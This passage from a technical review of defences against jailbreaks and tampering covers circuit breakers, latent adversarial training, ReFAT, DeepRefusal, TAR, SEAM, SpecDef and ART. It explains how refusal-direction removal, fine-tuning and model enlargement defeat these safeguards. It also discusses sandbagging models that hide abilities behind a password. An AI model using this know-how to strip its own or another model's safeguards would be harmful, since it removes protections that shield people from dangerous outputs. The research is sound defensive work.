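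Lu and colleagues trace the extra refusals to harmless questions whose activations lie close to harmful ones, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. Rerouting disturbs these along with the harmful text, because neither of its two losses explicitly separates them. X-Boundary, their own method, adds a third loss:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{refusal}}, h_{\text{borderline}})\big)$$

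Here $h_{\text{refusal}}$ is the trained model's activation on a refusal, and $h_{\text{borderline}}$ is the original model's activation on a harmless but sensitive question and its answer. Rerouted harmful text mostly ends up near the refusals, so pushing refusals away from the borderline questions also separates those questions from the harmful text. On all three models, this removed most of the extra refusals and raised the share of attacks that succeeded by at most about three percentage points.

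Circuit breakers can also make a model answer harmless requests with gibberish, which counting refusals can miss. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers did this 77% of the time and Mistral 7B 22.1% of the time.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the small side effects that Zou and colleagues reported. This may be partly because Wertheizer and colleagues used harmless requests chosen to sound harmful, while the original test used everyday ones. A developer who applies the method to a new model should still read a sample of its replies to harmless requests.

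Models that reason at length may need different training data. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), circuit-breaker training made only one of four such models safer and noticeably reduced their scores on maths problems. The researchers think the other models' replies were too unlike the circuit-breaker examples for the training to work. They were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune this one.

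### Contrastive representation learning

Rerouting tells the model which activations to avoid on harmful text but not where to go instead. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give it a destination. Contrastive learning trains a model to place similar items close together and different items far apart. Their loss for harmful text is

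$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \text{ReLU}\big(d(h', \bar{h}') - d(h', h) + m\big)$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ is the new one, $\bar{h}'$ is the average of the new harmful activations, and $d$ measures distance. The margin $m$ sets how much closer $h'$ must be to the average than to its old position. Suppose $m$ is 4 and the new activation is 2 away from the average and 5 away from its old position. The loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1, so training continues. Once the activation is 7 away from its old position, the sum is −1 and the loss is 0.

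A corresponding loss for harmless text keeps each activation close to its original position and far from the harmful average. Simko and colleagues show that the losses of circuit breakers and RepBend, another successor, are simplified cases of theirs. In a second version, inspired by latent adversarial training, they insert a small network that alters the activations to provoke harmful replies, so that the model learns from harder examples.

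They compared the methods on Llama 3 8B, using the published circuit-breaker and RepBend models. The HarmBench judge and a StrongREJECT judge that counted scores above 0.5 as successes each scored the embedding attacks. The StrongREJECT judge also scored the optimised prompts in this table. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Optimised prompts | Embedding attacks, HarmBench judge | Embedding attacks, StrongREJECT judge | Maths problems solved |
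|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 6.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Contrastive | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
| Contrastive, with harder examples | 2.5 | 75.6 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

The two judges gave very different results for the embedding attacks. Against circuit breakers, the HarmBench judge counted 37 successes among 41 requests and the StrongREJECT judge counted 12. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge often relies on a reply's opening words and marks the reply as harmful even when the rest is nonsense, as it often is with circuit breakers. Under the StrongREJECT judge, the two contrastive versions differ by only three requests, too few to say which is better.

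The contrastive models kept nearly all of their ability to solve maths problems, while RepBend lost about a third. Mistral 7B remained more vulnerable than Llama, though less so than with circuit breakers. Wertheizer and colleagues later found a greater loss of usefulness on Mistral, where the contrastive method led to gibberish on 33.6% of harmless requests and raised over-refusal by 17.6 percentage points.

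Wertheizer and colleagues' own method, AnchorRep, addresses a narrower threat, attacks developed on one open model and then used on another. Attacks tend to transfer between related models whose activations on harmful prompts have a similar structure. AnchorRep therefore trains the defended model so that this structure differs from a second model's, and adds further losses to protect harmless replies. On five models, at most 1.1% of transferred attacks succeeded, with no gibberish and at most 7.7 points more over-refusal. The defence was weaker against direct attacks. Embedding attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, which have 14 billion weights each.

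### A locked capability that stayed locked

Rerouting withstood both activation edits and fine-tuning in an August 2026 study that did not involve refusals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied models trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Evaluators use such models to practise finding hidden abilities.

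The researchers measured how much of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy they could recover without the password. On ordinary locked models, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. When they added representation rerouting to the lock, the same edit recovered −11% of the gap, so accuracy fell slightly below the locked level, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. If a model scored 25% when locked and 95% when unlocked, recovering 19% of the gap would raise its accuracy to only about 38%.

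Le and colleagues argue that the trained weights reroute the activations each time the model processes text, so later layers undo a fixed edit made earlier. The rerouting did not erase the ability. With the password, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of its level without rerouting, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary lock.

The result comes from only four training runs, and the models were hiding answers to school science questions, not refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model to comply may be easier than fine-tuning it to recover hidden answers, since a harmful reply doesn't have to match one correct option.

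Le and colleagues also tested a rerouted model that another group released. Their edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they scored only the chosen answer. But when they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery with coherent text averaged only 35% over three runs.

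## What does latent adversarial training add?

Circuit breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful text, whereas latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful text and trains the model to refuse anyway. "Latent" means that the disturbance acts on the model's internal activations instead of its input.

In ordinary adversarial training, the developer searches for text prompts that make the model comply with harmful requests, then trains it to refuse them. The search is slow because text comes in whole tokens. A program can't change a word slightly, so it has to try many substitutions and test each one. Latent adversarial training instead changes the model's activations, which are ordinary numbers, so a program can calculate which small change to each one would make a harmful reply more likely. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*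 (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) puts R2D2, which trains against optimised suffixes, at 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model) for every one that ordinary refusal training needs, and latent adversarial training at 11.

### An attack inside every training step

Split a model at some layer, and let $f$ be the layers up to that point and $g$ the layers after it. Latent adversarial training then solves

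$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the reply the developer wants, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\delta_i$ is the disturbance. The loss $L$ is large when the wanted reply is improbable. The inner step (max) keeps the weights fixed and looks for the disturbance that raises the loss most. The outer step (min) keeps that disturbance in place and changes the weights to bring the loss down. The two steps alternate, so each new disturbance targets the model as it currently stands.

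The bound $\epsilon$ limits the length of the disturbance. If $\epsilon$ is 1 and the search arrives at (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Without a bound, the search could turn the activations for a bomb request into those for a cake recipe, and training would teach the model to refuse cake recipes. If the bound is too tight, no allowed disturbance makes the model misbehave, and the training has little to correct.

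Many of the activations within the bound can't result from any text. Training on them may cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it also uses compute on states that a user with only the prompt could never produce.

### From unforeseen failures to jailbreaks

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to fix failures without examples of them. They explicitly did not aim to stop an adversary who can edit activations. Their method is untargeted, meaning the inner step only pushes the model away from the good reply.

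In their largest experiments, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mixture of good and bad replies and planted eight trojans, which are trigger words that make the model output a fixed nonsense phrase. They then trained it on good replies alone while disturbing either the input embeddings or the activations at layer 4 of 32. Disturbing the activations removed bad replies at least as well as disturbing the embeddings. It removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on the other, and some settings of both methods left trojans more firmly in place. They found latent training less predictable and harder to configure, and they did not test jailbreaks.

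The targeted form, from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pushes the model toward a particular harmful reply. The inner step minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\text{harmful reply}) - \log\big(1 - P(\text{refusal})\big)$$

and the outer step minimises the same expression with the two replies swapped:

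$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(\text{refusal}) - \log\big(1 - P(\text{harmful reply})\big)$$

Both probabilities are those of the disturbed model. Another loss, calculated without any disturbance, preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations.

Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful reply 0.05. (Real replies have many tokens and much smaller probabilities.) The defence loss is 0.16, so further refusal training would change the model little. If a disturbance moves the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the defence loss rises to 2.8, and training has a large error to correct. Latent adversarial training can therefore still improve a model that already refuses plain requests.

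Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations only at the request's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate bound for each layer. They combined this with refusal training and perturbations to the input embeddings. The table shows attack success rates and MMLU scores for Llama 3 8B as percentages, and the computation relative to refusal training.

| Training | Plain requests | PAIR | GCG | Reply already started | MMLU | Computation |
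|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 8.6 | 8.9 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 63.9 | 1 |
| With embedding and latent disturbances | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 61.3 | 9 |

The full method had the lowest attack success throughout, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. It is unclear how much of the robustness came from the latent disturbances. On Llama 2 7B, refusal training with embedding disturbances alone had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and the success rate of started replies from 27.7% to 4.3%. Adding latent disturbances gave the best average robustness on that model, but there was little room left to improve. On Llama 3, an untargeted version reduced general performance less but was much weaker against GCG and started replies.

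Latent adversarial training used about a thirty-sixth of the GPU time that R2D2 did on Llama 2. The attack success rates are less certain because they depend on the judge. PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 was 8.9% with the StrongREJECT judge used in the table, but 54.0% with the HarmBench judge. The training methods ranked similarly under both judges. The researchers also manually found prompts that got past the trained Llama 3.

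### Training with the refusal direction suppressed

Yu and colleagues replaced the inner search with a fixed disturbance, removing the refusal direction. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak, on three models, shifted activations roughly opposite to that direction. When they restored the activations along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen the same shift with one jailbreak text in one model.

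They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible disturbance, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of equal length, and refusal directions from the last few layers usually undermined refusal more than the random ones did. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction has little effect on any particular behaviour, so a direction can outperform 99 of them without being close to the worst possible.

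Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), minimises the average of

$$-p\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{direction removed}) - (1-p)\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{normal activations})$$

over harmful requests, where $p$ is the probability of removing the direction. On harmless requests the activations stay intact and the model practises giving helpful answers. Because training keeps changing the model, the program recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Once training ends, the model runs normally.

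The next table compares methods on Llama 3 8B. The attack rates are averages over three judges, and the 100 harmless questions come from XSTest. All figures except the passes are percentages.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction suppressed | Harmless questions answered | Forward/backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 0/0 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1/1 |
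| Embedding disturbances | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 11/11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11/11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5/1 |

Latent adversarial training helped against prompts but did little when the testers suppressed the refusal direction. ReFAT resisted this suppression much better on Llama, Mistral 7B (85.6% to 21.1%) and Gemma 7B (92.8% to 18.8%). Models trained with ReFAT refused no more harmless questions than models given ordinary refusal training, but the training data included 150 other questions from XSTest, which made this test fairly easy. Many of ReFAT's remaining failures against GCG involved replies in other languages or in slang, and Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied text.

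*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a method that suppresses the refusal direction at random positions during training. DeepRefusal computes the direction once before training and keeps it fixed. At each training step, every layer is selected with probability $p$, and every token in a selected layer loses its component along the direction with the same probability $p$. With $p$ at 0.5, this affects about a quarter of all layer-and-token positions. Because the positions are random, the model has to learn to refuse using whatever signal remains. In some examples, the reply also starts with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, and the model learns to refuse from there.

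The choice of $p$ involves a trade-off. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

| $p$ | GCG success | Success with refusal direction suppressed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 34.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 22.0 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Resistance to GCG improved steadily, but resistance to suppressing the direction appeared almost all at once between 0.3 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the model mostly refused more harmless requests. At 0.5 it refused 28.5% of them, 8.5 points more than with no suppression in training. Its general knowledge hardly changed, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. Ordinary refusal training also lowered the score, to 6.3, so it accounts for most of that drop.

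DeepRefusal's protection varied between models. On Llama 2 7B, it stopped every attack that suppressed the original model's refusal direction. When the testers computed a new direction from the trained model and suppressed that instead, 36.9% of requests succeeded, compared with 90.4% before training. Training against one direction had apparently left another that still controlled many refusals. This fits the finding by Wang, Miehling and colleagues that a model can have several refusal directions. On Mistral 7B, an attack that presents requests as computer code still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

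The two studies disagree about whether to recompute the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues did so with DeepRefusal, citing ReFAT, suppressing the direction in the finished Llama 3 still succeeded 75.8% of the time. ReFAT reported 10.4%. The studies used different training data, judges and methods of suppressing the direction, so either result may depend heavily on its settings. They agree about ordinary latent adversarial training, which barely lowered the success rate in Xie and colleagues' tests, from 92.5% against the original Llama 3 to 91.0% against the trained one.

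### Does the training spread refusal out or concentrate it?

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard Llama-2-7B-Chat with versions trained under embedding disturbances and under untargeted latent disturbances at layer 4. It found signs that training under constant disturbance makes the model rely on fewer directions for refusal, so that losing one matters more, although one might expect the reverse.

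They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those differences. They also removed each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. The results are given as percentages.

| Training | Variation along the main direction | Variation along the next direction | Requests still refused |
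|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Embedding disturbances | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 |
| Latent disturbances | 54 | 20 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training concentrates refusal and makes it easier to remove. Removing the latent-trained model's direction was also the most effective option in the other two models. But the share along the main direction rose by only about five points, while the share along the next one quadrupled, so the training may have added a second important direction more than it strengthened the first. The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is small and could be due to chance. The result for embedding disturbances is clearer, since the latent-trained model kept nearly twice as many refusals as the standard one.

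If refusal depends on one or two directions, anyone who holds the weights can remove it with a small edit that leaves the rest of the model nearly intact. Removing many directions would probably damage the model's other abilities too. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) suggests that training which teaches only explicit refusals may concentrate safety in a few easily steered directions, whereas safety built in during pretraining may spread more widely and be harder to erase.

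A model that keeps refusing without its old refusal direction may have spread the behaviour over many directions or moved it to a single new one. ReFAT's and DeepRefusal's attack rates don't show which happened, though DeepRefusal's result on Llama 2 looks more like a move to a single new direction, at least for some requests. Abbas and colleagues studied one small model from 2023 and one kind of latent training, so their result may not apply to the targeted form or to the methods that suppress the refusal direction.

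### Why fine-tuning is a different test

Latent adversarial training trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its activations up to a certain size, but this tolerance depends on the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes. Suppose a trained model gives a harmful request a score of 6 and refuses anything above 3. If disturbances can shift the score by at most 2, it can't fall below 4, so the model still refuses. But if fine-tuning changes the later layers so that they refuse only above 7, the model answers the request with no change in its activation.

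Fine-tuning can also exceed the bound. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so if 30 layers each shift an activation by 0.1 in the same direction, the total shift is 3. A very short fine-tuning run might stay within the range that adversarial training covered, so that training may delay the loss of refusals, but the min-max problem doesn't limit what longer fine-tuning can do.

Suppressing a direction and fine-tuning are separate ways to reduce a model's refusals. Arditi and colleagues found that either one cut the share of harmful requests refused by the standard Llama 3 8B from 95% to 1% or less. The fine-tuning took about ten minutes on one GPU. Blocking one method doesn't necessarily block the other, and Xie and colleagues explicitly leave fine-tuning out of their study.

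Sheshadri and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, not on models trained to refuse. They retrained each model on two relevant examples for at most 20 steps. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost test performance in models without latent adversarial training and 59.9% in models with it. The benefit is uncertain for any single method. With the better of the two forgetting methods, biology accuracy after retraining was 50.3% without latent adversarial training and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors over three runs were 5.8 and 7.4 points. The original model scored 62.5%, and guessing would score 25%.

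The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Hossain and colleagues, who tested 21 models, including versions of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial training and with ReFAT. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, mostly fine-tuning, with 40 combinations of settings for each kind. Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74, with the loss of general ability limited to 10%. A model's worst case could have come from an attack on its embeddings rather than from fine-tuning, so that figure alone doesn't show how much either training method slowed fine-tuning.

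## Can refusals be trained to survive tampering?

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for disturbed activations, but fine-tuning changes the weights. Several research groups have therefore looked for starting weights from which harmful training progresses slowly or damages the model. A developer who publishes a model has to build in all of this resistance before release. A company that hosts a model could use the same methods before customers fine-tune it.

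Researchers usually measure resistance to tampering in training steps, where one step is one update to the weights. Many tests concern hazardous knowledge instead of refusals. They often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. The developer trains the model to do badly on these questions, and testers see how quickly fine-tuning restores the score. Refusals are probably easier to undo, because a model that refuses still has the answers.

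### Simulating the attack in advance

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulate an adversary's fine-tuning while training the model. They assume the adversary has a limited budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps, because anyone who could pay for much of a model's original training could build one without safeguards.

Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. The developer then repeats these steps:

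1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an adversary would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become. For refusals, the loss is low when the copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would reduce that loss.
4. Apply that change to the original weights, together with a change that preserves performance on harmless text.
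5. Discard the copy and simulate another attack.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average harm after an attack. The second, the retain loss, combines the usual next-token loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the model's activations away from their original values. The $\lambda$ values set the balance between the two terms.

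An exact version of step 4 would trace how each original weight affected all 64 simulated updates, which would take far too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in each weight. Suppose a weight is 2.0 and the attack moves it to 1.4. If raising the weight from 1.4 would lower the loss, the developer raises the original weight slightly, say to 2.1. The same attack should then end at 1.5, where the model is a little less harmful. The shortcut works only to the extent that the next attack shifts the weight by about the same amount.

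The choice of loss in step 2 mattered a great deal. In the knowledge tests, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried raising the adversary's loss. The model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the adversary then recovered. Rewarding the attacked model for being uncertain about the next word kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

TAR's benefit for refusals was small. After five kinds of fine-tuning, attack success on Llama 3 8B averaged 63.9% with TAR, 72.5% with ordinary refusal training and 84.8% with circuit breakers. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR.) TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

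The knowledge results looked much better. With TAR, the biology score recovered to an average of only 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 61% to 66% for four other methods. The side effect was again large, with accuracy on unrelated subjects falling from 67.3% to 54.7%.

### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang proposed in 2025, tries to make harmful training damage the rest of the model. It works on gradients. Training lowers a loss by moving the weights in the direction opposite to its gradient. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give SEAM's main loss as the cosine similarity between two gradients:

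$$L_{\text{SD}} = \cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},\, \nabla L_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

SEAM trains a model so that its gradients for harmful answers and harmless text point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two weights. Before SEAM is applied, the gradient for harmful answers is (2, 1) and the gradient for harmless text is (1, 2), so their cosine is 0.8. One step of harmful training with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The change in each loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient and this weight change, so the harmful loss falls by about 0.5 and the harmless loss by about 0.4. The adversary gets a model that is better at both.

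If SEAM has turned the harmless gradient to (−1, −2), the cosine is −0.8. The same step then still lowers the harmful loss by 0.5 but raises the harmless loss by 0.4. If this continued, the adversary would end up with a model that agreed to write a phishing e-mail but could no longer write well.

By the same arithmetic, a step on harmless data would raise the loss on harmful data, which is good for an honest customer. But this holds only for small steps near the released weights. Gradients change as training moves the weights, and SEAM's loss does not directly control the gradients farther away.

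SEAM also trains the model to assign low probability to harmful answers and to give refusals. It has no separate loss for harmless text because its designers found that training on refusals better preserved the model's usefulness. Kuo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 63.0% after training with SEAM and to 47.4% after training with TAR.

### Noise and steep slopes

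RepNoise, a 2024 method from a team led by Rosati, trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. The aim is to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on. Circuit breakers also disrupt activations on harmful text, but their designers wanted to interrupt harmful replies, not to resist retraining.

Other methods try to slow the training down, whatever its content. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyse these methods through the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. The loss can be shaped like a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently toward the lowest point. Large steps bounce off the sides and climb out of the valley, so training has to use small steps, which make slow progress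 along the floor.

Suppose the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it. With a safe learning rate of 0.01, each step covers 1% of the remaining distance along the valley, and halving that distance takes about 69 steps. If a developer raises the curvature across the valley to 10,000, the safe learning rate falls to 0.0001 and halving the distance takes about 6,900 steps.

Rosati and colleagues built a method called SpecDef to make a model more sensitive to small weight changes without changing what it writes. It multiplies the strongest components of a few weight matrices by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect. For example, a weight of 2 turns an input of 3 into 6. SpecDef might replace the 2 with 2,000 and add a layer that multiplies by 0.001, so the output is still 6. If training then raises the 0.001 to 0.002, the output doubles to 12. The same change to the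 original weight would have raised the output only to 6.003.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point. Fine-tuning the unprotected model on harmful data raised its harmfulness score to 60% within 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of one million, the protected model broke down within about ten steps in every run. Smaller multipliers were less reliable and could speed up harmful training.

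The protection preserves refusals by blocking all fine-tuning, including harmless training. A hospital could use a SpecDef model as released but could not adapt it to medical notes. The researchers hope later versions can block training on only some kinds of data.

They also prove that an adversary who understands the protection can undo it by enlarging the model. Enlarging the affected part $k$-fold reduces an effective multiplier of $\alpha$ to $\alpha^{1/k}$. A threefold enlargement reduces a multiplier of one million to 100, and a sixfold one to 10. The developer can keep raising the multiplier, but the enlargement needed to undo it grows much more slowly.

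On a small model with 360 million weights, undoing multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million required making the model about 4, 6 and 10 times larger. Even for the largest multiplier, each training step took only 7.5 seconds, up from 2.7. That might put off someone with a single cheap graphics card, but not a well-funded group.

The proof relies on standard technical assumptions about the network. Rosati and colleagues argue that it covers any method for open weights that works by making harmful training take longer. It is less clear whether it covers SEAM, because SEAM tries to make harmful training damage the model as well as slow it.

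### Claimed and confirmed resistance

Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. A review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that tests by other teams support claims of resistance to only several hundred steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined two of the strongest claims of durability. RepNoise's designers had reported that a protected Llama 2 7B still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's designers had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. A revised version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and thanks several members of Qi's team for discussions.

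Qi and colleagues reran the original tests on the models the designers had released. The RepNoise test had always presented the training examples in the same order, so it gave the same result each time. When they shuffled the examples and ran the test five times, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

They also repeated three of TAR's original attacks, five times each. TAR's paper had reported biology scores near 25% for two of them and about 45% for the third. In the new runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR. The published scores fell within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate, but they did not show the worst case, which matters because an attacker can repeat the training until one run succeeds.

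An average can hide the same weakness. Suppose 20 of 26 attacks leave the biology score at 25% and the other six raise it to 65%. The average is about 34%, close to TAR's published 35.2%, but an adversary could use one of the six that worked. In the earlier version of TAR's biology test, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. TAR's results had shown that it was weaker against LoRA.

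The results also depended on the training software. When a widely used training library replaced the designers' own code, fine-tuning made the RepNoise model as harmful as an unprotected one, and the results varied less between runs.

TAR's resistance seems to have depended on the attacker's fine-tuning becoming unstable at the start. In the attacks that failed, the first gradients were so large that the updates probably wrecked the model. A modest change to the training schedule avoided this, and the biology score then recovered consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to make the protection last more than a few steps. It did in the simulated attacks, but real attacks could use settings the simulations had not covered.

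The results also depended on how the test was presented and graded. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on biology when graded only on which answer letter it ranked highest, but above 45% when given the same questions in its normal chat format and graded on its full answers. A second release fixed this but was too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

Neither method appears to have removed the information it targeted. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that its designers had used to preserve harmless abilities restored much of its biology score. A customer who fine-tunes on harmless data could therefore weaken these protections by accident.

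Qi and colleagues tested only the version of TAR that restricts knowledge, because its designers had reported only a small benefit for refusals. Rosati and colleagues later compared several defences on the same knowledge task at different learning rates. The table shows the average number of steps before Llama 3.1 8B scored 60% on the biology questions.

| Protection | Slowest learning rate | Second slowest | Fastest |
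|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 300 | 33 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |

A tester who used only the slowest rate would conclude that TAR and RepNoise had worked. At the fastest rate, TAR lasted 66 steps, more than six times as long as the unprotected model but far short of 5,000. Part of that difference arises because the unprotected model started with a biology score of 48%, compared with 25% to 33% for the others. A different model, whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its pretraining data, lasted longer than any of these.

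Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which adversary a safeguard can withstand, as makers of safes do. One standard safe rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools could not open the safe in 15 minutes. A developer making a comparable claim about a model would state which kinds of training the adversary may use, and how many steps and attempts are allowed.

### Training against a removed refusal direction

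Kuo and colleagues reported in May 2026 that TAR and SEAM also failed against methods that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves have easier ways to change its behaviour.

In response, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration means editing a model's weights to remove its refusal direction, and ART simulates this edit during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. ART computes a refusal direction at each layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then calculates a weight change that would make those answers less likely in the edited copy, and applies that change to the original weights. A second loss trains the unedited model to keep giving safe replies.

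ReFAT, described earlier, also trains a model with its refusal direction removed. But ReFAT teaches the model to refuse despite the removal, while ART makes harmful answers less probable in the edited copy. A model trained with ART could therefore avoid giving a harmful answer but not clearly refuse.

Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Llama 3.1 8B, both alone and combined with the other methods. Ten per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The figures are attack success rates, in per cent.

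| Protection | After fine-tuning | After removing a refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67 |

The researchers summarise ART's benefit as a 10% to 20% reduction in attack success. That roughly matches its effect here when added to SEAM and TAR, where it lowered the rate by 20 and 16 percentage points. Used alone, it lowered the rate more, by 34 points on Llama and from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B. ART alone had no effect against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best result there, but was no better than ART alone once the refusal direction was removed.

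The rates in the last column are high partly because, in their main tests, the researchers count a request as answered if any one of many edited versions of the model answers it. SEAM's fine-tuning result may also understate what its designers achieved, because Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on the dataset that TAR had used. On the other hand, ART faced the same kind of edit that it had simulated, and TAR's history suggests that results can worsen when the attack differs from the simulated one.

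ART made Gemma 3 1B refuse 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none. Adding ART to SEAM raised these refusals from 3% to 9%, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%. Llama's large loss of general knowledge under TAR is a bigger obstacle to combining the two methods. Its MMLU score had fallen by about 30%, to 47.4%, before any adversary tampered with the model.

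## What is left once the adversary holds the weights?

An adversary who holds the weights runs the model themselves, so they can leave out the system prompt and any steering vector. They can just as easily leave out Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter, because it comes as a separate file.

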